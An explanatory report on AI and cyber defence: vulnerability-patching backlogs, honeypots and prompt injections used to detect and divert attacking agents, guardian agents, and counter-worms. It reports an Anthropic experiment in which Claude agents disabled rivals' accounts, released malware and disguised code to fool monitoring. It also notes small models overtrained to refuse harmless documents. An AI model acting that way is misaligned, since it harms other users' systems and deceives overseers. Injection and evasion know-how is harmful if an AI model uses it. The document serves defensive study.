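The best controlled evidence on the first half of this process comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers had planted vulnerabilities in copies of widely used open-source programs, so they could check whether the systems found them and whether the patches worked.

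DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or 80%. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. A patch took about 45 minutes. Each task, which was a piece of software or a change to examine, cost about $152 on average. That figure is not the cost of repairing one flaw, and it excludes the prize money and the two years the teams spent building their systems.

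The totals combine the work of all seven teams, so no single system did this well, but the models of 2025 were much weaker than those available a year later. The contest is good evidence that agents can write working patches quickly and cheaply. It provides little evidence of how soon those patches reach users, because teams could score without a maintainer accepting their patches.

### Where the delay lies

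Anthropic publishes figures for the later stages in its open-source work. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside security firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by that firm as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
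| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. In May, Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, reproduced earlier totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched (6%). The patched share has doubled, but reported flaws without a known patch have tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Much of the queue forms before maintainers hear about the flaws. About 28,000 possible flaws had been neither reviewed externally nor reported directly. The firms had also confirmed 4,147 more flaws than they had reported. Some of those were duplicates or had already been reported by others, but Anthropic says many real ones were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

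The maintainers are overloaded too. Many are volunteers who were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports from others, and several asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, while DARPA's contestants needed 45 minutes to write a patch. Most of the two weeks is probably spent understanding, testing and scheduling the change.

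Companies fix their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, without having to persuade a stranger that the flaws were real. Patch the Planet's results suggest that working with a project from the start and sending a tested patch also helps. Its projects accepted 458 patches for 1,885 issues, about 24%. That figure is not quite comparable with Anthropic's 12%, because OpenAI counts issues it has identified, while Anthropic counts only flaws it has reported.

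Patrick Garrity is less forgiving of Anthropic in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Garrity found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, and only 15 of those fixes were new since September. He called this "a staggering failure".

That figure is probably too low. Garrity traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic's researchers and models, more than twice the 217 fixes in the ledger, which he notes Anthropic updates only in occasional batches. Comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings also makes fixes look rarer than they are, since nobody can patch a flaw that Anthropic hasn't reported. Even so, the higher count of 629 is small for seven months' work by one of the most capable models.

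Garrity's doubts about the quality of the reports are harder to dismiss. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws the maintainer will not fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). It also does not cover reports that skip the review. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings straight to maintainers who request them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 that curl published, the project rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet decided on nine.

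If six of the 25 decided reports were real, Stenberg had to examine about four reports for each minor flaw he could fix. OSS Scanner shortens Anthropic's queue partly by moving the work of checking reports to the maintainer. These figures come from one project, so they don't establish how accurate the scanner is in general.

### Less time to fix each flaw

When researchers find a flaw, they usually tell the maintainer privately and publish the details later. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts Anthropic's usual wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic will allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure. The new limits do not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed. Infosecurity Magazine's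 *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, is moving more slowly, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in 2028.

Anthropic's reason is that a flaw no longer stays secret for long. If one model can find it, another probably can too, and an attacker may be using that other model. Garrity's figures offer some support. The ledger had two findings marked as duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November. Some of the increase may come from Anthropic updating its records, but Garrity had warned that other people would find the same flaws while reports waited in the queue.

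A short deadline helps if it makes a maintainer act sooner, but if the maintainer has no time to act, attackers learn about the flaw from its publication while users are still exposed. Anthropic promises to include advice and, where possible, a patch with each report, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. Repairs take two weeks on average, so 30 days is enough for a maintainer with one serious flaw to fix, but perhaps not for one with twenty.

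### Who should get the best models

Restricted release is meant to give defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. Makers of browsers and cloud services can use this head start well because they fix their own code, and many update users' software automatically.

The lead looks too short for open-source software as a whole. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched another 532 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, just over three a day. At that pace, clearing the flaws already reported would take nearly four years. This estimate is rough because many of the unreviewed reports may be wrong and Anthropic probably misses some patches. But even if only a third of the reports need a patch, patching them would take over a year.

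Anthropic and OpenAI also choose which organisations get the lead. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, the software developer Willison welcomed the project but called the restriction bad news for "those of us who are not trusted partners". A small company may run the same software as a bank and face the same attacks, but not get the bank's chance to search its own code first. Anthropic has acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

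Defenders outside the United States also risk losing the AI models they rely on through a US government decision. OpenAI began its $1 billion offer in the United States and planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks, and Anthropic's June expansion included foreign organisations. But Anthropic also reported that the US government had issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that the Dutch government had a different concern, Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks on its own.

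In August, Anthropic adopted a compromise that gives defenders Claude Mythos 5's findings "but not the model itself", as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) puts it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a business customer can have the model scan its code and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes. A person must approve each patch, and the customer cannot ask the model to write an attack.

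A scanning product is a sensible way to reach more defenders with less risk, and it suits routine checks of one's own code. It is less suited to emergencies, because investigators need to ask new questions as the evidence comes in. Such a product could not have replaced the Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in.

The Open Secure AI Alliance argues from such cases that defenders need both open and closed models. Its supporters concede that people can misuse open models or remove their safeguards. But Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA Along with Other Top Companies is Introducing the Open Secure AI* relays the argument that keeping a model's weights closed does not stop determined attackers from finding powerful AI elsewhere. The criminals who run commercial models on stolen keys are good evidence of this. However, nobody can recall an open model the way a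 company can cancel a stolen key. Nvidia also has an interest in the outcome because it sells the chips that people use to run open models.

The two sides agree more than it seems from their slogans. Defenders who need to keep their data private or control their own tools can often manage with an open model that is several months old. Restricting access is most justified when a new model can find flaws that no earlier model could, and becomes less justified as other developers catch up. Delaying open release would serve both purposes, as long as defenders outside the chosen group could use the results in the meantime.

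### Selling protection from a danger they helped create

A common complaint about these programmes is that AI companies build models that are good at hacking and then sell protection against them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that OpenAI, for example, announced its offer on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates as a critical cyber risk. The $1 billion consists of access to OpenAI's products, training and support, so it probably costs the company much less than that. A water utility that comes to depend on Daybreak may have to pay once the credits run out.

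The companies reply that the danger will come whatever they do. Anthropic wrote at Glasswing's launch that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. The open letter reproduced in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* likewise refers to models "around the world". The software also had these flaws before any model found them.

This reply is partly right. If Anthropic had stopped work in 2025, other developers would probably have reached the same level later, and the flaws would still have been there. But the delay would have given maintainers more time. The leading companies strongly influence the speed of progress, so they share responsibility for it.

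Garrity makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic exaggerated the danger as marketing. Only two of the 442 vulnerabilities he traced to the company are known to have been used in attacks. This doesn't settle whether the danger was real, because the purpose of finding a flaw early is to fix it before attackers can use it.

A better reason to criticise the companies is how they spend their money. At launch, Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in credits as in donations, and its $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, is also in credits. OpenAI has committed $17 million to open-source security in a mixture of credits and direct support. Anthropic itself says the work now lacks people's time. Credits can pay for agents to find more flaws and to draft and test patches, but not for a volunteer to spend a week deciding which patches are safe to release.

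## Experiments in detecting, trapping and fighting hostile agents

While some researchers work on patching the flaws that agents might exploit, others have tested ways to recognise hostile agents, trick them or stop them with other agents. In the laboratory, they can now often identify the model behind an attack. Stopping the attack is harder, because newer models resist the tricks that worked in 2024, guardian agents miss many attacks, and an automatic response can shut down the service it is meant to protect.

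### Looking for agents among millions of attacks

In late 2024 Palisade Research put decoy servers online to find out how many attackers were language models (Reworr and Volkov, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, 2024). The servers accepted remote logins and had ten internet addresses in various countries. Some had names that suggested government defence work, and the researchers made sure that search engines popular with hackers listed them.

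Most attacks on such servers come from simple programs that run a fixed list of commands and cannot understand English. Reworr and Volkov therefore planted text in the login greeting, in files and in the replies to common commands. One message offered a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president. Visitors that answered "Washington" were then asked to write a poem about their original purpose, which might reveal their operators' instructions.

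A curious person could also respond to the planted text, so the researchers used response times to tell agents from people. In their own tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most simple attack programs were as fast as the agents, so timing was useful only for visitors who had responded to the planted text.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents, or roughly one per million attempts. One of the eight followed the planted instructions with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect it was a person playing along.

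The count of eight may therefore be too high. It may also be too low, because an agent that ignored the planted text would have looked like an ordinary program. The ratio also compares visitors with attempts, and one program can make thousands of attempts. Still, agents were clearly rare in this kind of mass attack at the time. The count ended in January 2025, before any of the criminal and state campaigns described above, so it doesn't show how common agents are now. Symantec's honeypot caught Skynet in 2026 without any planted text.

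### Why detection matters

In May 2026, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, most of them at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divided defence against attacking agents into four jobs: delaying the spread of dangerous abilities, defending targets, detecting agents and disrupting them. They consider all four necessary, but want governments and companies to make detection "a strategic priority".

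Their main reason is that the other work depends on detecting attacks. A defender must notice an attack before it can cut off the attacker's servers or learn which of its own defences failed. Governments also have little evidence of how common such attacks are, and researchers know very little about the traces that agents leave.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' chances of success. For example, The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, has 32 steps. If a defender has a 2% chance of noticing each step, independently of the others, the attacker has about a 52% chance (0.98^32) of completing all 32 unnoticed. Raising the defender's chance to 5% per step reduces this to about 19%. In practice the chances are not independent, because an agent that can avoid one alarm may also be able to avoid the rest.

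The report predicts that agents will be hard to detect because they can vary their methods, divide an attack among models from several companies, and strike many industries at once. It recommends more honeypots, AI systems that sort security alerts, and faster sharing of warnings. It also proposes digital identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. A malicious agent has no reason to identify itself honestly, but if all legitimate agents carried an identifier, an agent without one would attract attention.

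### Traps that reveal the attacker's model

Newer traps can help identify the model and scaffold behind an attack. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built a fake server that offers passwords for a group of substations. To get the passwords, a visitor has to name the model it runs on and write a few routine documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment. Agents usually comply because the request looks like ordinary paperwork.

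In tests with 15 models, two such traps identified the right model in 90–92% of runs. Most of the accuracy came from the agents' own answers. The agents often named an old model first, so the researchers compiled a list of commonly borrowed names and took the first plausible name that was not on it. Across three traps, this method identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

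When an agent gave no usable name, the researchers compared its writing with samples from known models. Alone, this method identified the correct model in 45% of runs on one trap and 54% on the other, compared with about 7% for guessing. To identify the scaffold, another trap delayed its reply for 150 seconds and recorded when the caller stopped waiting, since scaffolds have different time limits. Combined with a few similar tests, this trap identified the correct scaffold out of four in 92% of runs.

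A defender who knows which model an attacker is using could work out which company might be able to cut the attacker off. But the attacker can lie about the model. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the usual method fell from 95% to 8%. Writing style was much harder to disguise. It identified the model in 77% of those runs, compared with 81% when the agents had no instruction to lie. A defender who expects lies should therefore ignore the name and examine the writing. Identifying models by their writing worked partly because the researchers already had samples from all six models on the same trap.

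Every visitor in these experiments was an attacking agent, so the results do not show how often such a trap would mistake a person or a harmless agent for an attacker.

Attackers can also learn to avoid traps. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the warning signs, and 19% without the list. They expect any published trap to lose its value, so they use Claude Opus 5 to design new ones. After each trial, the researchers ask the attacking agents whether they suspected a trap, and another agent uses the answers to improve the design.

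### Prompt injection as a defence

An agent that attacks a computer has to read what the computer sends back, so a defender can plant instructions in its replies. In a Cambridge master's dissertation, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, Heckel (2024) tested this by placing honeypots among the targets in a simulated network. The honeypots' login messages contained prompt injections meant to divert the agent from its attack. Heckel reported that the injections were effective, and argued that a defender could use the same method to run commands on the attacker's machine.

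The dissertation also found that the best downloadable models of mid-2024 were about as good as a leading commercial model at simple attacks on known flaws. This made the defence attractive, because no company can switch off a downloaded model, but the model might still obey text it reads.

Prompt injection has become less effective as a defence. In November 2026 Pasquini and colleagues described it as "generally unreliable" against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5. It also alerts the agent to the trap. Developers have trained models to resist injection so that strangers cannot hijack their customers' agents, and attackers who use those models get the same protection. The Claude reviewer that twice refused hackerbot-claw's planted instructions would probably have been just as hard for a defender to divert if it had been the attacker. Prompt injection may still stop an agent that runs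 on an old or weak model, as some agents that depend on hijacked servers probably do.

A defender also cannot control which agents read the planted text. If the librarian's agent from the first section opened the page, a request for a poem would do little harm, but an instruction to delete the agent's files would be an attack on an innocent user.

Other researchers try to waste the attacker's time. Pasquini and colleagues describe two systems, AgentSnare and AgentTrap, that give the agent fake files and responses to keep it away from the real target. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes luring the agent into an isolated "shadow". These decoys act only on the defender's own systems, whereas a trap that runs code on the attacker's computer may damage a machine hijacked from someone else.

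### Guardian agents

Another agent might stop a hostile agent when planted text does not. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, tested this in teams of agents that planned trips, wrote software or did similar office work. They secretly told one agent to get the others to do something harmful, such as sending spam or deleting a user's files. The rogue agent lacked the tools to do this itself, so it had to persuade one that had them.

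The researchers then added a guardian agent, which read the messages between the other agents and ended the run if it classified one of them as malicious. An attack counted as a success if a rogue agent in at least one position in the team brought about the harmful action. The last column below is approximate because it applies the reported reduction to the original success rate.

| Model used by the team | Attacks that succeeded without a guardian | Reduction with a guardian | Attacks that still succeeded |
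|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 27% | 55% |
| Mistral Nemo | 59% | 63% | 22% |
| Command R | 49% | 30% | 34% |

The guardian helped every team, but least with GPT-4.1, probably the most capable of the four models. Nöther and colleagues found that models that did better work were generally easier to manipulate, although the reasoning model Qwen3 was the most resistant overall. All these models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that many attacks got past the guardian.

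The researchers also ran 500 harmless episodes in each of five settings. An AI judge gave the teams' plans an average of 3.67 out of 5 with a guardian and 3.56 without one, which was not a significant difference. This is good evidence that the guardian did not often interrupt honest work, but it cannot rule out rare mistakes. Even if the guardian had made no wrongful stops in the 2,500 episodes, the true rate could be as high as about 0.12%, enough to swamp the power company in the earlier example with false alarms.

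A guardian of this kind protects a team whose messages its operator can read, so it would not help against a stranger's agent whose messages the defender never sees. The guardian would also have to resist persuasion, which GPT-5.6 Sol did not always do when it analysed the Hugging Face attack. Operators also cannot rely on ordinary agents to act as guards, since none in that attack alerted a human.

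### What training against attack can cost

Developers can also train a defensive agent to resist manipulation, but this can make it worse at its job. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) compared small Llama and Mistral models before and after training against prompt injection. On 97 harmless tasks, models trained with two common methods failed at the first step 46–77% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the originals. Some refused to use their tools, and others wrote tool calls that the scaffold could not read. An attack could not have caused these failures, because the models had not yet received any outside text.

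The effect on completing whole tasks varied much more. One trained Mistral model finished only 1% of its tasks, compared with 51% before training, because it kept retrying until it ran out of steps. A Llama model that failed at the first step in 77% of tasks recovered well enough to finish 80%, compared with 87% for the original model. Meta's own version of the training reduced completion only from 87% to 86%, so good training can avoid most of this loss.

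Some of the trained models also became worse at recognising attacks. The original Llama model refused 83% of difficult malicious requests, but after training with the two common methods it refused only 37% and 27%. The original refused no harmless technical documents, while the trained models refused 71% and 25% of them. Li and Zhao think the models had learned to react to words such as "bypass" instead of understanding what a text was for. This would be a serious fault in a defensive agent, which constantly has to read about attacks.

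The models in this study had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the results may not apply to frontier models such as the Claude reviewer, which caught both injections and still finished its work.

### A fight over one server

In August 2026 Anthropic tested what happens when agents with incompatible goals meet unexpectedly. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three copies of the same Claude model working on one server. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the same program in a different language, but didn't tell them about each other. It watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

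All the models quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Some released self-copying malware or disguised their code as another agent's. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, planned to make its Rust version of the program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

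How the fights ended depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after an agent had locked out its rivals and then restored their access. In many peaceful endings, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest between the three versions, and in one of these the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

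None of these agents was malicious, but each could reasonably have seen the others as attackers. A defensive agent could make the same mistake when it finds an unfamiliar program changing files on its network. The program might be an intruder, a contractor's agent or another department's defensive agent. If that program also has orders to protect its work, each agent will treat the other's response as further evidence of an attack. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, warns that two agents could cause a security incident because neither understands the other's "intent or authority".

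The test does not show how often this would happen. Anthropic gave the agents incompatible goals and extensive control of the same machine, and they had nobody to consult during the fight. A well-run company would restrict its agents' access and might tell them about one another. However, Anthropic says that real behaviour it had observed inspired the experiment.

The high truce rate may not apply to real attackers either, because Mythos 5 reached its truces with copies of itself that had honest goals. A malicious agent could offer a truce and use the time to steal more data, so a defensive agent that always trusted such offers would be easy to fool. It would do better to limit the other agent's access temporarily and ask a human to find out who had authorised it.

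Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that adding more agents may not correct a mistaken suspicion. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while individual members held the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In a defensive coalition, the one agent that knew a suspicious program was legitimate might fail to mention it, or the others might ignore what it said.

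### False alarms and how to provoke them

Whether an agent should act on an alarm without asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, L the harm that a quick response would prevent, and F the harm of shutting down something legitimate. Acting at once is worthwhile on average if pL > (1 − p)F, or equivalently if p > F/(F + L).

Suppose that wrongly blocking an employee's login costs $50, while blocking a real thief saves $50,000. The agent should block the login if there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the alarm is real. If wrongly disconnecting a hospital's records system costs $500,000, and disconnecting it during a real attack saves $1 million, the agent should disconnect it only if that chance is more than about 33%. So if only one alarm in a hundred is real, the agent should block the login automatically but leave the records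 system running until someone has checked. These amounts are invented, and a hospital would also have to consider harm to patients.

The calculation assumes that false alarms are accidents, but an attacker can cause them on purpose. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a username can lock out its owner. The same trick can do more damage against a defensive agent with more power. If the agent disconnects any server that appears to be attacking others, an intruder can get it to disconnect a hospital's main server by making that server look like the source of an attack. The disguised code in Anthropic's test shows that current agents can try to blame someone else without being told to.

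Attackers might also put attack-like phrases into a harmless log to exploit a badly trained guard that reacts to particular words. If many organisations use the same guard, the same phrases could work on all of them. Agents that share a model often make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their copy of a project the same name.

Reversible responses, such as slowing a connection or suspending one password for ten minutes, also limit the damage from false alarms that an attacker triggers on purpose. The agent should need a person's approval, or a second sign of attack that an outsider could not easily fake, before doing anything more drastic. Limiting how many machines it may disconnect in an hour would also contain the damage from a mistake. But an attacker could use up that limit with false alarms before starting the real attack, so the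 agent would still need a way to reach a person quickly.

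## Programs that entered other people's machines to clean them

Many attacks come from computers that have been taken over without their owners' knowledge, and a defensive agent that stays on its own network cannot repair those computers. In August 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, discussed the Toronto worm in *Import AI 467* and wrote that people may need to release their own agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones (Clark, 2026).

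Long before language models existed, programmers released counter-worms, which spread as other worms do but remove another worm or close the flaw it uses. Police forces have also cleaned other people's computers, with a court's permission and much more cautious tools.

### Reaper and the objections to "good" viruses

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the US research company BBN, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between large computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. It displayed the message "I'm the creeper: catch me if you can". His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself, and in 1972 he wrote Reaper, which moved across the network deleting Creeper.

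Reaper worked under very easy conditions. At most 28 machines could run Creeper, all of them used the same operating system, and their operators were collaborators who had agreed to the experiment.

By the early 1990s several people had written viruses to hunt other viruses, and users disliked them as much as any other infection. Bontchev's *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* collects the reasons from members of an online forum. The writer of such a program cannot control where it goes or test it on every machine it might reach, and recalling the copies is almost impossible if it has a bug. Antivirus software may flag a helpful virus, and the machine's owner then wastes as much time on it as on a harmful one.

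Even a virus that asked for permission could be dangerous. Bontchev imagined a hospital computer that had to run an urgent program for a patient while the virus waited for somebody to click "yes". He also thought that a program that doesn't copy itself could usually do the same job with less risk. But he accepted that some self-copying programs, such as automatic updates, could be useful if they met conditions that answered the objections.

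### Welchia, the worm that installed a patch

In August 2003, the Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows. About a week later, another worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Its author had set it to delete itself in January 2004.

Welchia looked for new targets by sending huge numbers of pings, short messages that check whether a computer is there. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* warned the university's staff and students of heavy traffic and random restarts.

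The US Navy fared worse. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia brought web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill. The Navy's antivirus software had kept Blaster out, so Welchia had nothing to remove. The Navy had also been testing Microsoft's patch for about a month and was preparing to install it that week. Captain Chris Christopher, one of the network's managers, wished the Navy had installed it two days earlier. But the Navy was testing the patch because earlier ones had caused problems, and Welchia was written to install it without giving owners a chance to test it.

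In September Welchia got into the State Department's network. Staff disconnected Washington from embassies abroad for nine hours while they assessed the damage, according to Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003). Consulates could not check visa applicants' names against a database of suspected terrorists and criminals. IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* adds that the department denied that the database itself had been infected. The shutdown was therefore a reasonable response to an unknown intruder, and Bontchev's forum members had predicted this kind of disruption.

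In a message to a security mailing list, Nicholas Weaver, a Berkeley computer scientist who studied worms, called the Navy's experience "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms (Weaver, 2003). He passed on a report that three-quarters of the network had been unusable. Route Fifty's figures suggest closer to half, if each of the network's nearly 97,000 users had one PC.

Welchia may not have been well-meant. Weaver and Ellis (2006) say in *White worms don't work* that it left a backdoor, a hidden way for its author to return, and that it patched machines mainly to keep competitors out. Criminals often close the flaw they came in through for the same reason. Such patching also hinders counter-worms, which may be unable to enter a machine that the first worm has patched.

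### Why a counter-worm usually arrives too late

Weaver and Ellis simulated a race between a malicious worm and a counter-worm that spread at the same speed among 300,000 vulnerable computers. When the defenders released their worm after 0.01% of the computers were infected, it typically saved less than 3% of the total. With any later release, it had almost no effect. Even if both worms started together, the counter-worm would save only half of the computers on average.

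At 0.01%, the malicious worm has 30 copies and the counter-worm has one. If both populations double at the same rate, the ratio stays at 30 to 1 until no vulnerable computers remain, and the counter-worm ends up with about 3% of them. A faster counter-worm would do better, but Weaver and Ellis point out that an attacker can copy whatever makes it faster.

Releasing the counter-worm automatically would save time, but the best worm detectors of 2006 raised about one false alarm a day. Limiting where the worm can go is also hard, because many organisations use the same private network addresses. A worm restricted to one company's addresses could travel on a laptop to another company and keep spreading.

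Weaver and Ellis conclude that nobody needs a counter-worm. An owner who agrees to the repair can install an ordinary update program, which reaches only the intended machines and can deliver a patch faster than a worm could. If the owner hasn't agreed, the worm's author is committing a crime. The argument is convincing for company networks, but it doesn't help with a camera or router whose owner will never install anything.

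### Hajime and BrickerBot

The Mirai botnet was made up of neglected devices of this kind. Its attack in 2016 left Amazon, Reddit and Twitter unreachable for many users. Two anonymous programmers tried to remove the devices from the botnet.

The Hajime worm, which researchers discovered in October 2016, infected the same kinds of devices as Mirai. An early estimate in SecurityWeek's *White Hat Hacker Created Mysterious IoT Worm, Symantec Says* was 130,000 to 185,000 infected devices. Once inside a device, the worm blocked four ports, the numbered channels that programs use to communicate over a network, because attackers often got in through them. In a signed message, the worm's author claimed to be a well-meaning hacker.

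Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* acknowledges that Hajime made the devices it infected safer. But the worm also left a backdoor, and its modular design meant that its unidentified author could later have turned the devices into a huge botnet. The protection was also temporary. University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Hajime vs. Mirai, A Botnet Battle?* explains that Hajime changed only the device's working memory, so a restart erased both the worm and its repairs, leaving the device open to infection again.

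BrickerBot was more drastic. Its author, who used the names The Janit0r and The Doctor, called the project "Internet Chemotherapy". Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices* summarises an interview in which he said that the program had 84 routines for securing devices. If a device was so badly designed that none of them could protect it, his "Plan B" was to wipe its storage. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs* describes how the program overwrote the storage with random data. Owners then had to reinstall the device's software, if they could, or buy a new device.

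BrickerBot's author claimed to have disabled 10 million devices before retiring in late 2017. He also listed outages he said he had caused at internet providers, according to Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices*. F5, a network-security company, repeats the total only as an allegation. If the total is right and replacing a device cost just $10, the owners could have lost up to $100 million. By comparison, Engadget reports that Sony, the target of Mirai's 2016 attack, put its lost net revenue at about $2.7 million. That attack affected many other companies too, but the owners of the disabled cameras and routers had not attacked anyone.

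BrickerBot's author worried that it had a "deleterious effect on the public's perception" of the danger, according to SC Magazine's *BrickerBot creators announce retirement from active operations*. Researchers kept warning of new botnets that faded within weeks, which made the warnings look like false alarms. BrickerBot's author also published his code, which reportedly included an attack on a previously unknown flaw, so criminals could use it too.

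Bruce Schneier had objected to such projects years earlier. In *Benevolent Worms* (2008), on his blog Schneier on Security, he wrote that programmers like such worms because persuading people to install patches is tedious and writing a worm is fun. His main objection was that a worm takes the choice of whether to patch away from the machine's owner.

### Removals with a court's permission

The FBI has also changed other people's computers without asking them. Since 2016, US court rules have let a single judge issue a warrant to remotely search hacked computers in many parts of the country, and the FBI has used such warrants to delete malicious programs.

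In early 2021 attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used mail-server program, and left behind web shells, small files through which an outsider can send commands to the server. Many owners removed them, but hundreds remained in April, when a federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to remove the rest. The FBI copied each web shell as evidence, then used it to send the server a command that deleted only that file. It did not patch the flaws or look for other malicious code, so some of the cleaned servers were still open to attack.

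A later operation involved hundreds of home and small-office routers in the United States that Chinese state hackers had hijacked to disguise their attacks on critical infrastructure. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted the hackers' program and blocked the routers from contacting the machines that controlled them. The FBI had first tested the procedure on the relevant Cisco and Netgear models. The department said the procedure did not disrupt the routers' normal functions or collect the contents of communications. An owner could undo the changes by restarting the router, but this would leave it open to reinfection, as with Hajime.

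A year later the department announced a larger operation against PlugX, a spying program that Chinese hackers had put on Windows computers. French police and the security company Sekoia had found that a command could make the program delete itself. The FBI tested the command, checked that it did not affect anything else on the computer, and sent it to about 4,200 American machines under nine warrants.

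The FBI's tools did not spread. They went only to machines that investigators had already identified as infected, and they did the same thing on each, so testing them on a few machines helped predict how they would behave on the rest. The FBI notified owners afterwards, directly or through their internet providers. The security company ESET has proposed that governments check any code they deploy against the old objections to good viruses. The FBI's operations avoid most of those objections, but not the one about consent. The statements that nothing went wrong come from the US government, which carried out the operations.

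This care takes time. The PlugX warrants ran from August 2024 to January 2025, whereas Welchia infected hundreds of thousands of computers within about five weeks. An American warrant also doesn't cover a computer in Brazil or Vietnam, so cleaning up a worldwide botnet requires similar action in many countries.

### What a victim may do in return

A private company has no comparable power. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation and take information from it, or to deliberately damage it by sending it code. The law exempts authorised police and intelligence work but not victims who retaliate. A victim can block the attacker's traffic, keep records and set traps on its own network, but it may not break into the attacker's server, even to delete its own stolen files.

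Some members of Congress have tried to change this. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have let victims leave their own networks to identify an attacker, interrupt an attack or destroy stolen files. Victims would have had to notify the FBI first, and could still have faced lawsuits from anyone they harmed. Neither version passed. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed that the president license private operators to pursue cybercriminals by issuing them letters of marque, which once let private ships seize enemy vessels.

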